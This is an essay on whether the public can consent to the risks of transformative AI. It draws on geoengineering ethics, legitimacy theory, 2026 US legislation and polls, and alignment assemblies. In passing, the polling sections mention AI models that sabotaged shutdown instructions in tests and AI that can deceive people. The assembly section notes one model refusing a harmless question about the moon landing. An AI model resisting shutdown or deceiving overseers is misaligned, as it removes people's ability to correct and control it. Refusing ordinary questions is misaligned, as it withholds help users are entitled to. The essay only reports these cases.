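# Can a Whole Population Consent to the Risks of Transformative AI? Votes, Polls, Citizens' Deliberation and the Example of Geoengineering

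## What would it mean for a whole population to consent to a risk?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A small number of companies are trying to build it, and some want to go further and build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some experts, including people who run these companies, think such systems could harm or end civilization, and people who think the risk isn't worth taking cannot opt out of it.

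In medicine and in much of ordinary life, a person who wants to expose someone else to a serious danger has to get that person's consent first. It is harder to say whether eight billion people could consent to a danger they all face. Much of the careful work on this question comes from research on solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management (SRM), which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the stratosphere. Like transformative AI, SRM would affect everyone at once, and researchers have argued since 2009 about who would have to agree to it.

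### The complaint against the companies

*The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion essay in Truthdig, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are engaged in a form of tyranny because they never asked the public about building a technology that their own leaders call potentially lethal. The essay recalls that in 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of a plan to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a governance board, but no such board exists. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), a study of whether a superintelligence could ever hold legitimate authority over people, reports that prominent researchers regard building one without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition.

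In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a related charge against scholars who study human extinction and global catastrophe. They argue that the field grew up around values few people hold, including the belief that humanity ought to become posthuman. They think it is dangerous to give a tiny minority "privileged influence over the fate of Homo sapiens", more so in carrying out policy than in studying it, and they want a wider range of people to decide which risks are worth taking. Their reasoning applies almost unchanged to AI developers, but it supports a say in the decision, which is less than a right to refuse. It rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A voter on the losing side of a referendum has had a say but has not consented to the result. Critics of AI companies often conflate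 the two demands, although they lead to very different institutions.

A more radical objection is that asking people would not help, because nobody can validly consent to a system whose behaviour nobody can predict or explain. It draws on two papers by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person. So nobody can predict precisely and consistently what it will do, even knowing its final goals. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand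 some of the explanations they did get. These are claims about safety engineering. The objection about consent also needs the premise that permission counts only when the person giving it understands what they are permitting.

With that addition the conclusion follows, but the premises establish less than they seem to. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. His own example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose makers could predict that it would try to win but not which moves it would make. Similarly, a surgical patient does not need to know every cut the surgeon will make in order to consent, but does need a fair idea of the possible outcomes and their odds. The argument therefore has to rest on ignorance about outcomes.

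Estimates of the risk vary widely. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), the host asked Yampolskiy about his published odds of extinction, above 99 per cent, and Yampolskiy explained the figure as a way of saying that a controlled superintelligence is impossible. Truthdig attributes an estimate of 25 per cent to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and one of 20 per cent to Elon Musk. None of these estimates is based on past cases, because there are none.

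### What informed consent requires

In medicine, informed consent is voluntary permission from a competent person who understands what is proposed and is free to refuse. The philosopher Wong likewise writes in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that consent is invalid when it results from ignorance, incompetence, coercion or manipulation.

Yampolskiy disputes that people can meet the condition of understanding, and *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) raises the same difficulty about personal data, because the complexity that makes AI systems capable also makes it practically impossible to tell people what their consent may lead to. The gap in understanding is wider for catastrophic risk. Wong distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known or knowable, from uncertainty, where they are not, and doubts that any mechanism could remedy public ignorance when the scientists themselves are deeply uncertain.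 Still, consent in medicine can be valid despite uncertainty. Nobody knows how a new drug will affect the first people to take it, but their consent is valid if the researchers tell them this and they are free to refuse.

That makes freedom to refuse the most important condition, and a shared risk removes it. *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management* (Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, 2013) compares two people who are each considering a trial of an antidepressant. Neither person's choice exposes the other to any risk. In a climate experiment, nobody can take part unless everybody does. Likewise, if a superintelligence escaped control, someone who has never used a computer would be as exposed as the engineer who trained it.

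Geoengineering would also affect generations not yet born, and Wong observes that a rule of actual consent would require permission from people who do not exist. Extinction through AI would prevent those generations from existing, and a bad but survivable outcome might fix the conditions of their lives. Even if everyone alive consented, that would not count as consent from future generations. It might not be enough even for the living, since Wong agrees with the philosopher Stephen Gardiner that consent cannot normally justify some things, such as slavery.

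Even if every living person could be reached and could understand the question, a unanimity rule would let a single refusal block the decision. If one person in a million refused, that would be about 8,000 refusals among 8 billion people. If each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the probability that all 1,000 candidates for a clinical trial agree is $(1-10^{-6})^{1000}$, or about 99.9 per cent. The probability that everyone in the world agrees is $(1-10^{-6})^{8\times10^{9}} \approx e^{-8000}$, which is effectively zero. Independence is a simplification, because real refusals would cluster by country and creed, but no plausible clustering would make unanimity achievable. A clinical trial doesn't need unanimity anyway, because it can go ahead without the candidates who refuse.

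### Explicit, implied and hypothetical consent

Informed consent from each person is only one way to understand what it means for people to agree. Wong examines three models used by writers on risk and technology policy, and finds problems with each. He writes about geoengineering, and the applications to AI below are illustrations.

Explicit consent is permission that each affected person actually gives. It confers legitimacy most directly, because people can regard the decision as their own. Wong objects that nobody could obtain it, because there are too many people, some of them unborn, and they face a choice that they can neither fully understand nor escape. He adds that legitimate institutions can make illegitimate decisions, so agreeing once to an institution does not seem to be enough, and people would have to agree to each decision it made. For AI, this would mean a worldwide vote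 before each dangerous model was trained, and another for its successor a few months later.

Implied consent is permission inferred from behaviour. An official may infer that people would accept a new technology because they already accept one about as risky, or because their purchases reveal how much risk they will tolerate. Wong objects that this inference needs an objective measure of when two technologies are equally risky, and that no such measure works for real uncertainty or highly improbable disasters. The inference also assumes that people hold the same values as citizens that they show as shoppers, and that these values don't change over time. Even if someone could defend all of this, the experts who held the measure would be deciding for everyone else, an objection Wong calls the charge of technocracy.

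In the familiar AI version of this argument, the public has agreed to what the companies are doing because ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months of its launch. This is weak even without Wong's objections. Many users know little about the product's costs and dangers, and some use it because they fear falling behind colleagues who do. Yampolskiy remarked in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*) that people click "I agree" on ordinary software without anyone knowing what they are agreeing to. A person can also want help with a spreadsheet and not want anyone to build a superintelligence. I think most defenders would have to grant that the decisive problem is the people who use no AI at all, since they run the same risk but do nothing from which their consent could be inferred.

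Hypothetical consent is permission that people would give under specified conditions, though nobody has asked them. In an idealised version, which Wong traces to John Rawls, the test is what fully rational agents would choose under a fair procedure. A less idealised version includes real conditions such as scarcity and unequal power. Hypothetical consent is the easiest model to apply because it requires no contact with the public. But since people have not actually agreed, its authority must come from the values built into the procedure, and one might as well appeal to those values directly instead of to consent. Wong also doubts that everyone could accept any one set of values here, since geoengineering bears on people's ideas of a good life and a good society.

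What a rational person would accept depends on who describes that person. A developer might reason, for instance, that any rational person would accept a small chance of extinction in return for cures and great wealth. Some of the thinkers whom Cremer and Kemp criticise hold that never becoming posthuman could itself be an existential catastrophe. Someone who wants their grandchildren to be human would assume different values and reach a different answer.

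Wong argues that the right model of consent depends on how one thinks people should govern themselves. Supporters of participatory democracy, who think decisions are legitimate to the extent that the people subject to them have helped deliberate about them, will find explicit consent the natural standard. For supporters of representative democracy, hypothetical consent to the institutions may be enough. Wong also draws on the anthropologist Steve Rayner's suggestion that implied consent suits people who trust markets. He therefore argues that even if people cannot directly decide on something, it does not follow that they cannot consent to it.

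The point weakens the case of AI critics who treat "nobody asked me" as a decisive objection, but it helps the companies less than it might appear to. People who believe in representative democracy want representatives to make the decision, and a company's board represents its shareholders at most. Only the market view lets a private firm proceed because people buy its products, and that view doesn't address non-users.

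### From consent to legitimacy

Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer changed their minds about how far to rely on consent. In 2009 they proposed rules for large SRM experiments, modelled on the ethics of research with human subjects. Under these rules, as Morrow and colleagues restated them in 2013, researchers should get the global public's consent in some appropriate form before they begin (the Principle of Respect). They should also protect basic rights, keep risks low relative to benefits and try to distribute both justly. No experiment should last longer, cover a wider area or be more intense than is needed to test its hypothesis. The rules cover only experiments big enough to alter the climate of a region or of the planet, so they would not apply to the release of a few tons of aerosol from one aeroplane.

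Even in 2009, Morrow and colleagues allowed that proxy consent, given by national representatives on people's behalf, might be enough. By 2013 they had decided that universal individual consent was the wrong standard, because it would make SRM experiments impossible and societies rarely require it for other collective decisions. Governments change tax rates, fluoridate water and sometimes conscript soldiers over the objections of many citizens. Morrow and colleagues argue that political legitimacy justifies such decisions, as consent justifies individual ones. By legitimacy they mean an institution's actual right to make binding decisions for people, including those who disagree, and not just a widespread belief that it has that right. The right does not cover a decision taken without the required quorum, and correct procedure would not legitimise stripping an ethnic minority of its civil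 rights.

Morrow and colleagues judge which institution could have this right over the whole world's climate by using the Complex Standard, a test that the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane devised for global governance bodies. The test first requires the ongoing consent of democratic states. They find this too narrow for SRM, because much of humanity lives under undemocratic governments, and they would also want the agreement of at least the larger and less illegitimate of these. China is their clearest example of a major state outside the democratic group.

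The next three conditions concern the institution's conduct. Minimal moral acceptability requires that it not persist in serious injustice, which Buchanan and Keohane understand as the violation of human rights. Institutional integrity requires that it keep to its stated mission and methods. The United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme failed this condition when corruption let Saddam Hussein and other officials profit from oil sales meant to benefit the Iraqi public. The institution must also deliver a net benefit compared with the feasible alternatives, including having no formal institution.

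Morrow and colleagues consider the last requirement, transparency and accountability, the most important. The institution must publish what it is doing in a form that outside groups can understand, and those groups must be able to challenge its aims and penalise it for failing. Even if the UN General Assembly voted unanimously to hand SRM research to a panel of benevolent experts whom nobody could monitor or sanction, Morrow and colleagues say, the panel would be illegitimate because, like a benevolent dictatorship, it could too easily abuse its power.

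If an international body licensed the training of the most powerful AI models, consent of states, integrity and respect for human rights would raise no difficulty peculiar to AI, but accountability would. Rost points out that delegation works because those who delegate can monitor the agent, judge its performance and take the power back. He is writing about an AI that itself governs, but the problem also applies to a human licensing body. Consent is supposed to be ongoing, but if the body approved a system that nobody could afterwards understand or switch off, the public could not withdraw its consent. It could dismiss the officials but would still be living with the system.

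Morrow and colleagues also restrict their conclusion to experiments. Deploying SRM would involve longer commitments and more serious consequences, and they leave open what would make it legitimate. It might require a stricter application of the same standard, or additional criteria such as a larger role for the General Assembly or for more directly representative bodies. The distinction between experiment and deployment may not apply to AI. On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy argued that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but a sufficiently capable system is dangerous even during testing. If that is right, permission to experiment with superintelligence would have to meet the stricter conditions for deployment, which nobody has yet specified.

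Whether legitimacy replaces consent is disputed. Wong reads the 2013 account as resting either on hypothetical or implied consent to the institution or on people delegating their decisions to it. The Complex Standard partly supports his reading, since its first condition is a kind of consent, though given by states rather than persons. Morrow and his co-authors do, however, give up the individual's veto.

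### Ordinary risks and the costs of stopping

One objection to keeping some form of veto is that it would also forbid ordinary activities. Driving to work endangers every pedestrian on the route. If everyone put at risk had to agree first, nobody could drive, heat a house with gas or go out with a cold. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Wong cites on the problems of explicit consent in risk policy, has suggested avoiding this problem by treating a person's exposure to a risk as acceptable when it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers and pedestrians are mostly the same people at different times, and nearly all of them gain from having roads.

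This justifies the risks of ordinary life, but it does not obviously justify those of AI development, where a few firms create the danger, everyone bears it, and nobody has shown that the gains will be shared. If developers could show that the benefits would reach everyone and that the risk was small, they would have a case that did not depend on anyone's consent. The dispute would then be about the size of the risk and the distribution of the gains, which are the questions the public and the experts know least about.

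The other objection is that halting AI could also harm people who have not agreed to it, for example by delaying a treatment for someone who is dying now. Cremer and Kemp describe, and reject, the view that a permanent stall in technology would itself be an existential catastrophe. Yampolskiy replies that a halt need not mean giving up much. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that narrow systems, built for a single job such as predicting how proteins fold, could supply most of the benefits at far less risk. He has not measured this, and patients whose treatment might be delayed could want better evidence.

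Medical ethics offers a stronger reply. When people refuse to join a trial, their refusal may delay a cure for others, and doctors respect it anyway. Consent protects people from what others would do to them without entitling them to the benefits the experiment might have produced. The reply is strongest for a pause, because a later generation can end a pause but nobody can undo an extinction. In 2024 Yampolskiy himself favoured a pause until developers could show they had the necessary means of control, but by 2026 he was calling for a permanent ban.

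But to enforce a ban, governments would have to forbid researchers and firms to do work that many of them want to do, and some would refuse to consent. So neither building superintelligence nor banning it worldwide would satisfy the unanimity rule. The rule can be used to decide between them only if one counts as the default, and people who disagree about AI also disagree about which one that is.

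## Do elections, laws and opinion polls show consent to AI risk?

If eight billion people cannot each give permission, their representatives might give it for them, as a parent can consent to surgery on a small child. In medicine, this proxy consent counts only if the parent actually makes the decision, knows roughly what could go wrong, can refuse, and can change their mind while there is still time.

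A legislature would have to meet the same conditions to consent to the risks of transformative AI for its citizens. It would have to vote on whether companies may build such systems, with the danger stated. Its members would need information held mostly by the companies, such as test results for unreleased models. A "no" vote would have to stop the work, which requires a law and someone to enforce it. The legislature would also need a way to withdraw its approval later, which is the hardest condition to meet if nobody can switch the system off. It could approve development in stages and vote before each one, but that helps only if the irreversible step doesn't happen during a stage.

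### The American record

Many of the leading developers are American, so the United States is the natural place to test this. Its closest thing to a national agreement on AI is a White House accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, without any involvement from Congress. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backs a rapid expansion of data centres despite local objections, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A 2026 executive order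 lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but developers can choose whether to take part (Newsday, 2026).

The accord's terms weaken the argument that Trump, as an elected representative, gave a form of proxy consent by signing it. The terms assume that the companies will keep building AI and call for them to do so carefully. Because the scheme is voluntary, it also gives the government no power to refuse.

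The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would be a real refusal of consent. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator has safety rules in place, and make it policy to seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Congress could repeal such a law at any time, so a refusal is much easier to reverse than an approval.

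Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and it has not passed. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress whose members had struggled to agree even on milder rules. Voting the bill down would not amount to consent, because members might oppose it if they would rather license superintelligence research than ban it, or if they think 20 years is too long a sentence.

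Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, but the result is hard to read as a verdict on AI. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. People vote for a candidate's whole platform, and many had little choice between positions on AI. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that potential Democratic presidential candidates avoided the question of a pause, although midterm candidates in both parties were quicker to support a pause on data centres. Shortly before the election, 39 per cent of American adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

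Some voters did get a direct vote on local data centres. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, and Political Wire (November 2026), in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, reported that the data centres lost almost everywhere. Voters really did refuse them, but mostly for reasons other than AI risk. Capital B (November 2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers*, found opponents talking about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Someone who votes against a data centre because of the water it uses may have no opinion about superintelligence, and the company can still train its model in another state.

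### Silence, and the people who have no vote

Congress has let AI companies carry on, even though it has heard the warnings and has the power to act. Its inaction leaves the companies legally free to continue, but it does not show consent, since people are legally free to do many things that nobody has agreed to.

Silence can express consent when people know what the question is and can easily object, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks. But Congress has held no vote on whether to accept the risk of AI, and objecting is hard because a bill has to get through both houses and usually past the president. A majority of members could want to stop the AI companies and still fail. The public doesn't seem to see Congress's silence as a considered decision either. When the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked adults in March whether "the government is doing enough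 to regulate the use of AI", 74 per cent said no, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. Representatives are entitled to disagree with their voters, but their judgement can't stand in for the voters' own until they have made a decision.

Even a unanimous Congress would represent only about 4 per cent of the people at risk. It has no more authority to consent for someone in Lagos or Jakarta than a stranger has to consent to your operation. Because one country's permission can expose the whole world to the danger, a country that refuses protects nobody if another goes ahead. Cappelletti reports that the prospect of China continuing alone is a central argument against sweeping American restrictions. Sanders answers it by citing Reagan and Gorbachev's negotiations over nuclear weapons, and so concedes that an American law would not be enough.

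### What the polls asked

Polls measure people's views of AI directly, which neither the accord nor the midterms did. Their most reliable finding is that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, using a panel recruited by probability sampling. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, by the AP reporters Ortutay and Sanders (2026), reports that 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". The majority included 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Seven months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same share, 63 per cent.

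People can think AI is moving too fast for reasons that have nothing to do with catastrophe. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and nearly as many said the same about protecting jobs. A CBS News poll published in September 2026, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI development over a rapid one aimed at staying ahead of countries like China, but they did not agree on who should regulate it (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

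Other polls have asked about stopping AI development. In September 2026, before Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill, a polling firm called Data for Progress put the proposal to a sample of over 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68 per cent supported it, including 63 per cent of Republicans, and 25 per cent opposed it. The proposal combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so respondents who wanted only one had to accept or reject both. The bill may also cover more than respondents realised. Sanders's office says it would ban systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and some existing models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in tests.

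The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults from the firm Bryson Gillette in the autumn of 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that respondents first read a definition of superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. This last statement may have alarmed some people. Afterwards 64 per cent said that developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*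 (2025) reports that 64 per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI and 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37 per cent supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development later, or simply liked anything that sounded cautious.

The best evidence on poll wording comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which recruited 1,007 likely voters through opt-in web panels in June 2026 and had them choose between pairs of policies. One option, which the survey called a ban but other pollsters would call a pause, would have barred systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

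| Survey | Proposal | Alternative offered | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Dreams, on Data for Progress | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | None | 68% |
| Future of Life Institute | Pause advanced AI immediately until proven safe | None | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute | Build no smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | None | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute | Bar AI more powerful than today's until proven safe | No regulation | 63% |
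| AI Policy Institute | Bar AI more powerful than today's until proven safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Some of the variation comes from the wording. "Slow" doesn't imply giving anything up, "pause" implies that the benefits will still come, and "ban" sounds permanent. But the last two rows describe the same policy, and support for it drops by 42 points when people can choose mandatory standards instead. Respondents can answer this way without being confused. If the policies run from strict to loose, with standards in the middle, a person who likes standards best can still sensibly prefer a ban to no rules.

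All of these surveys are American. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) covered 32 countries and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Being excited about AI is not the same as accepting a chance of extinction, but the regional difference is a reason not to treat American opinion as representative of world opinion.

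### Missing consent and a mandate for a ban

The polls do not support the claim that Americans have agreed to the present course. In the Bryson Gillette survey, only 16 per cent wanted superhuman AI to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 5 per cent thought the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests.

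Americans' lack of consent to AI risk doesn't mean they have chosen the Sanders-Casar bill, just as a patient who hasn't agreed to an operation hasn't necessarily asked for another treatment. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between mandatory standards and a temporary ban, they chose standards by 66 per cent to 21.

The lack of public consent is a stronger argument against companies building superintelligence than for any particular law. Supporters of a ban reasonably argue that a surgeon who lacks a patient's consent doesn't operate, and nobody has to organise a majority against the operation first. If building superintelligence requires the public's consent, the companies ought to stop now, whatever people think of any particular bill. That may be right, but a government that wants to imprison researchers for up to 20 years needs authority of its own, and a favourable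 poll doesn't supply it.

### How large a majority would be enough?

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would stay in place until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't say how much support would count as "strong", whether the public is American or global, or how to measure its agreement.

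In the institute's own survey, 64 per cent of people objected to superhuman AI. This included 30 per cent who wanted it never to be built and 34 per cent who wanted proof of safety first. If scientists supplied that proof and the second group accepted it, they and the 16 per cent already in favour would make up half the population. Another 16 per cent had ambiguous views. It is unclear whether half would count as strong buy-in.

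The economist Martin Weitzman did propose a number for solar geoengineering. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) starts from the fact that spraying reflective particles is so cheap that one determined country could do it alone. Without rules, the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for everybody, which Weitzman calls the free-driver problem. Frontier AI costs far more, but a company that expects to profit from it can likewise set the pace for everyone else.

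In the model, each person has a preferred level of geoengineering. Every unit above that level costs the person $a$, and every unit below it costs $b$. Suppose a share $p$ of the population wants more than the current level. If the level goes up by one small unit, each of those people gains $b$ and each of the others loses $a$, so the total loss falls when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,a, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

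If too much is three times as bad as too little, then $a=3$, $b=1$ and the threshold for an increase is 75 per cent. In a group of 100 where 70 people want more, an increase means those 70 gain 70 units in total and the other 30 lose 90. If 80 want more, they gain 80 units and the other 20 lose 60. By the same reasoning, a reduction needs the support of only $b/(a+b)$, or 25 per cent. Weitzman proves that a level which survives every vote under these rules also has the smallest total loss. When $a$ and $b$ are equal, the rule becomes ordinary majority voting.

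Weitzman chose the ratio of three to one "somewhat arbitrarily" and says a more cautious person might want a four-fifths majority. The proof also requires everyone to have the same $a$ and $b$, and losses to grow linearly, so that going two units too far is exactly twice as bad as going one. Weitzman calls this a very strong assumption and admits he has no strong foundation for it.

The rule works much less well when a catastrophe would be irreversible. If too much AI is 99 times as bad as too little, the threshold rises to 99 per cent, and it approaches unanimity as the ratio grows. People would have to agree on the ratio before they voted, but the ratio depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which is what they disagree about most. A patient who hopes AI will find a cure might even say that too little AI is the worse mistake. Straight-line losses are also a poor description of a technology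 where one step too far could kill everyone. The rule is safe for geoengineering because a 25 per cent minority can reverse an increase, but nobody could do that after an extinction.

Americans in the AP-NORC poll were giving an opinion about the pace of AI development, not casting a binding vote on a defined change, and most of the people affected live in other countries. The rule therefore can't be applied to the poll, even though only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly, far short of the 75 per cent needed to speed it up, and 64 per cent said "too fast", well above the 25 per cent needed to slow it down.

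The AI Policy Institute's figures show how fragile such a reading would be. Suppose its temporary ban is the lowest level of AI development and mandatory standards are the next level up. Moving from the ban to standards would need 75 per cent support, but standards got 66. Moving from standards down to the ban would need 25 per cent, but the ban got 21. Because 13 per cent were unsure, neither change would pass, and whichever policy was already in force would stay. If the unsure are excluded, standards would pass with 76 per cent, but that is only one point above the threshold and the survey's margin of error is 4.2 points.

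### Can a majority be trusted with the decision?

Any voting rule short of unanimity lets some people impose a risk, or a prohibition, on others. A healthy majority could vote to delay a treatment that a sick minority needs. A majority could also be badly informed, and few people have studied how AI systems fail.

Supporters of democratic decision-making reply that somebody will decide, and that for now a small group of executives and investors does. This group is also a minority, with a great deal of money at stake, and it is hard to see why its appetite for risk should count for more than other people's. Basic rights can protect minorities from the worst decisions, and a high threshold such as Weitzman's gives them more weight than a simple majority would. The democratic remedy for public ignorance is to inform people.

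It is unclear whether better-informed people would be more willing to accept the risk. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 72 per cent of the high scorers objected to developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of the low scorers. The test may have skewed this result, because its correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, which worried people are probably more likely to have heard. By contrast, 46 per cent of people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, as did 52 per cent of those who work in AI, some of whom earn their living from it. A single poll can't show whether either group would change its mind after hearing from the other.

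## Can organised public deliberation supply the missing consent?

Polls usually ask people for their views before they have learned much about a question or heard from anyone who disagrees with them. Organisers of public deliberation instead recruit a sample that resembles the population, give its members information and let them discuss the question before asking what they think. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), a call for grant proposals, describes successful deliberation as leaving people closer to consensus or with a deeper understanding of why they disagree. Informed consent requires understanding, so deliberation seems a better way to seek it than a poll. Britain has held a public dialogue on solar geoengineering, and AI companies have taken part in several public deliberations on AI since 2023.

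### How an alignment assembly works

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research organisation, has run many of these exercises, which it calls alignment assemblies. They are structured processes that gather public views on how to build or govern AI. One it ran with Anthropic in 2023 is the easiest to follow, because *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in detail.

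Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an attempt to have the public write a chatbot's constitution, the list of principles a company uses to train a model. The organisers chose to ask American adults, and a survey company recruited 1,002 of them to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people without that background had submitted confused statements in trial runs.

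Participants then went to Polis, an open-source website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". The organisers wrote 21 statements to start, and anyone who had cast 30 votes could add more. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as for the AI to report illegal activity.

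Polis looks for agreement by first looking for disagreement. Its software puts people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into clusters, which it treats as opinion groups. Here it found two. For each statement $s$, the organisers multiplied together the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group $g$ would agree with it, and called the result group-aware consensus (GAC):

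$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 90 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller support a statement. The statement has 73 per cent support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement with 73 per cent support in both groups scores 0.53.

The organisers kept statements that scored above about 0.72, roughly the score of a statement that 85 per cent of each of two groups agrees with. They chose this threshold because it gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and not for any democratic reason. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds, since 85 per cent support in each of five groups would give only 0.44.

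*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", while Huang and colleagues argue that the scoring helps protect against a tyranny of the majority. The scoring gives nobody a veto. It protects a minority that votes as a bloc and is large enough to form its own group, but not dissenters scattered across both groups.

The participants voted on each other's statements but did not discuss them. Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberation might have produced a more reflective result, and that showing people examples of how a model behaves would have helped. So this assembly improved on a poll mainly by letting people write the statements themselves.

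### What the assemblies changed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and the other using the company's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of language and maths, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories the researchers measured. People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful and the company's slightly more harmless. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why it was real and the other model refused to answer.

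The exercise had a smaller effect on a product that people use. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the company added one principle from the exercise to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, released in 2024. The principle was about being understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities. Anthropic had already published most of the other principles in 2023.

The Collective Intelligence Project had run an earlier assembly with OpenAI, in June 2023, on which AI risks concern the public most. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that 1,000 Americans took part on All Our Ideas, a website where people see two statements at a time and pick one. The highest-ranked of the 136 statements expressed a wish for people to understand AI systems fully and a worry about overreliance on things they don't understand. The second called for sufficient regulation,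 and the lowest-ranked called for scrapping regulations and letting the technology "run wild". Advanced AI, a category that included the danger of AI agents taking over, ranked sixth out of 15.

OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would consider the findings and respond to them. Its staff met six of the participants. In its written response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough testing, and otherwise mostly described work it was already doing. The nonprofit Citizens Foundation (2023) defends the exercise by pointing out that participants wrote all five of the top-ranked statements, so they did more than approve an agenda that experts had set. That is a fair point, especially as the organisers had written 92 of the 136 statements.

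Since then the Collective Intelligence Project has started Global Dialogues, in which it recruits people online around the world and asks them about scenarios and trade-offs. In the first pilot, 1,200 people in 68 countries answered forty questions in eight languages. The project's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) says that more than 75 per cent preferred international coordination on AI to each nation going its own way. A similar share said they would give up significant benefits, including advances in health, to prevent any single actor from dominating AI. The second result bears directly on the argument that AI's benefits justify its risks, although domination by one company or country is a different danger from extinction.

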